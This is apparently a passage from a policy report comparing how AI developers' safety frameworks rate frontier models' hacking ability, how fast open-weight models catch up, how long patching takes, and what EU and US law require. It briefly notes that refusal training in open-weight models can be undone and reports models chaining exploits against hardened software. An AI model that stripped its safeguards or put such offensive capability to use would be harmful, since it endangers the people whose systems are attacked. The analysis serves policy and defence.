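Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) measures the added harm against a world without generative AI. A model that helped thousands of criminals exploit old, unpatched flaws in hospitals could therefore reach Google's threshold without devising a new attack, but it would not reach OpenAI's Critical level. A model that could find a new way into well-protected networks would reach the Critical level even if hardly anybody was likely to use it for harm. Google's wording better fits the attacks seen so far, while OpenAI's is closer to describing the ability to search without a template.

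The thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems and automated research. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the policy did not require it to, as hugobowne notes in *Overview*, a summary of the model's safety documentation. Anthropic assesses cyber offence in tiers under a separate framework, which it publishes to comply with California law.

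### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and on 1 September it concluded that the model had reached that level. OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's attacks on current products than to its perfect score on ExploitBench. Besides the browser attack described earlier, Astra had combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control of the machine from an ordinary account.

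These examples clearly involve new flaws and well-protected software. However, the first condition requires "many" critical systems, and one browser and one operating system may not be enough, although OpenAI may have had other evidence. Irregular's finding that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets is another reason to doubt that this condition was met. The alternative condition gained support in December, when AISI reported that Astra had succeeded on Zero Energy.

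A Critical rating places stricter conditions on a model's release but does not ban it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the lower "High" level needs enough safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the July incident. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted a major one on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. It released Astra to the public on 3 September, less than four weeks after first warning that the model might be Critical.

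### How quickly open-weight models follow

Monitoring, bans and identity checks depend on the developer controlling access to the model. Nobody can apply them to every copy of an open-weight model, and the developer can't withdraw those copies later. Refusal training is part of the model, but users who have the parameters can often undo it easily.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a delay of four months. On longer attacks in simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Through most of 2025, the delay had been six to ten months. AISI considers the result on simulated networks weaker evidence because it tested the models on only a few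 networks.

The open-weight models were also much cheaper. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much ($12.50 per task versus $0.28), based on the developers' advertised prices.

Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models reached comparable autonomy in finding and validating vulnerabilities within months. Across twelve benchmarks, the delay is reportedly about eight months. The newer GLM 5.3 reportedly succeeded in 12% of 410 attempts at browser exploits, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be chance.

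If open-weight models stay four to eight months behind, they should match Mythos Preview between August and December 2026, and Astra between January and May 2027. AISI warns that the past delay does not predict whether they will repeat Mythos Preview's unusually large jump. The GLM 5.3 result suggests that they have nearly done so on one kind of task.

Their arrival also weakens the case for guarding other models. Google's framework lets the company consider what is already public. If similar models are available with few safeguards, releasing one more adds little risk. This is reasonable for any single release, but it lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standards. Anthropic used to promise to meet its strictest safety recommendations whatever its competitors did, and it gives this worry as a reason for dropping that promise.

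### What a few months can achieve

A delay gives defenders with access to the best models time to find flaws before attackers can search equally well. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix more than 270 flaws in Firefox, and updates reach most browsers automatically. A four-month delay can be enough for software like that. Each new closed model can also give those defenders another head start.

Most software takes longer to patch. In the Zero Day Initiative's records, makers typically needed three to four months to fix a reported flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding that a fix for software on company computers can then take more than six months to reach 90% of the machines. The two steps together can take nine months or more, which is longer than any recent estimate of the delay before comparable open-weight models appear. Many companies would therefore still be installing fixes when those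 models appeared, even if their suppliers had started searching for flaws on the first day.

A few months is also too short to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages or replace medical devices that nobody can update. The time helps an organisation little if neither it nor its suppliers have access to the strongest models. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic has since widened access, and its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes a $35 million fund of free usage for groups that help open-source maintainers.

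### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. It does not set a level of hacking ability above which a developer must restrict a model. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act lists cyber offence among the risks developers should assess. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's requirements for these models since August 2026, and it can order a model off the European market. Such an order would not remove copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

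That California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. These include cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but only if the incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Most of the break-ins in the companies' reports would fall far below that threshold.

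Congress had not passed a comparable federal law by early December 2026. The main proposals would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Such a law could delay a release by an American company, but both open-weight models that AISI tested came from China.
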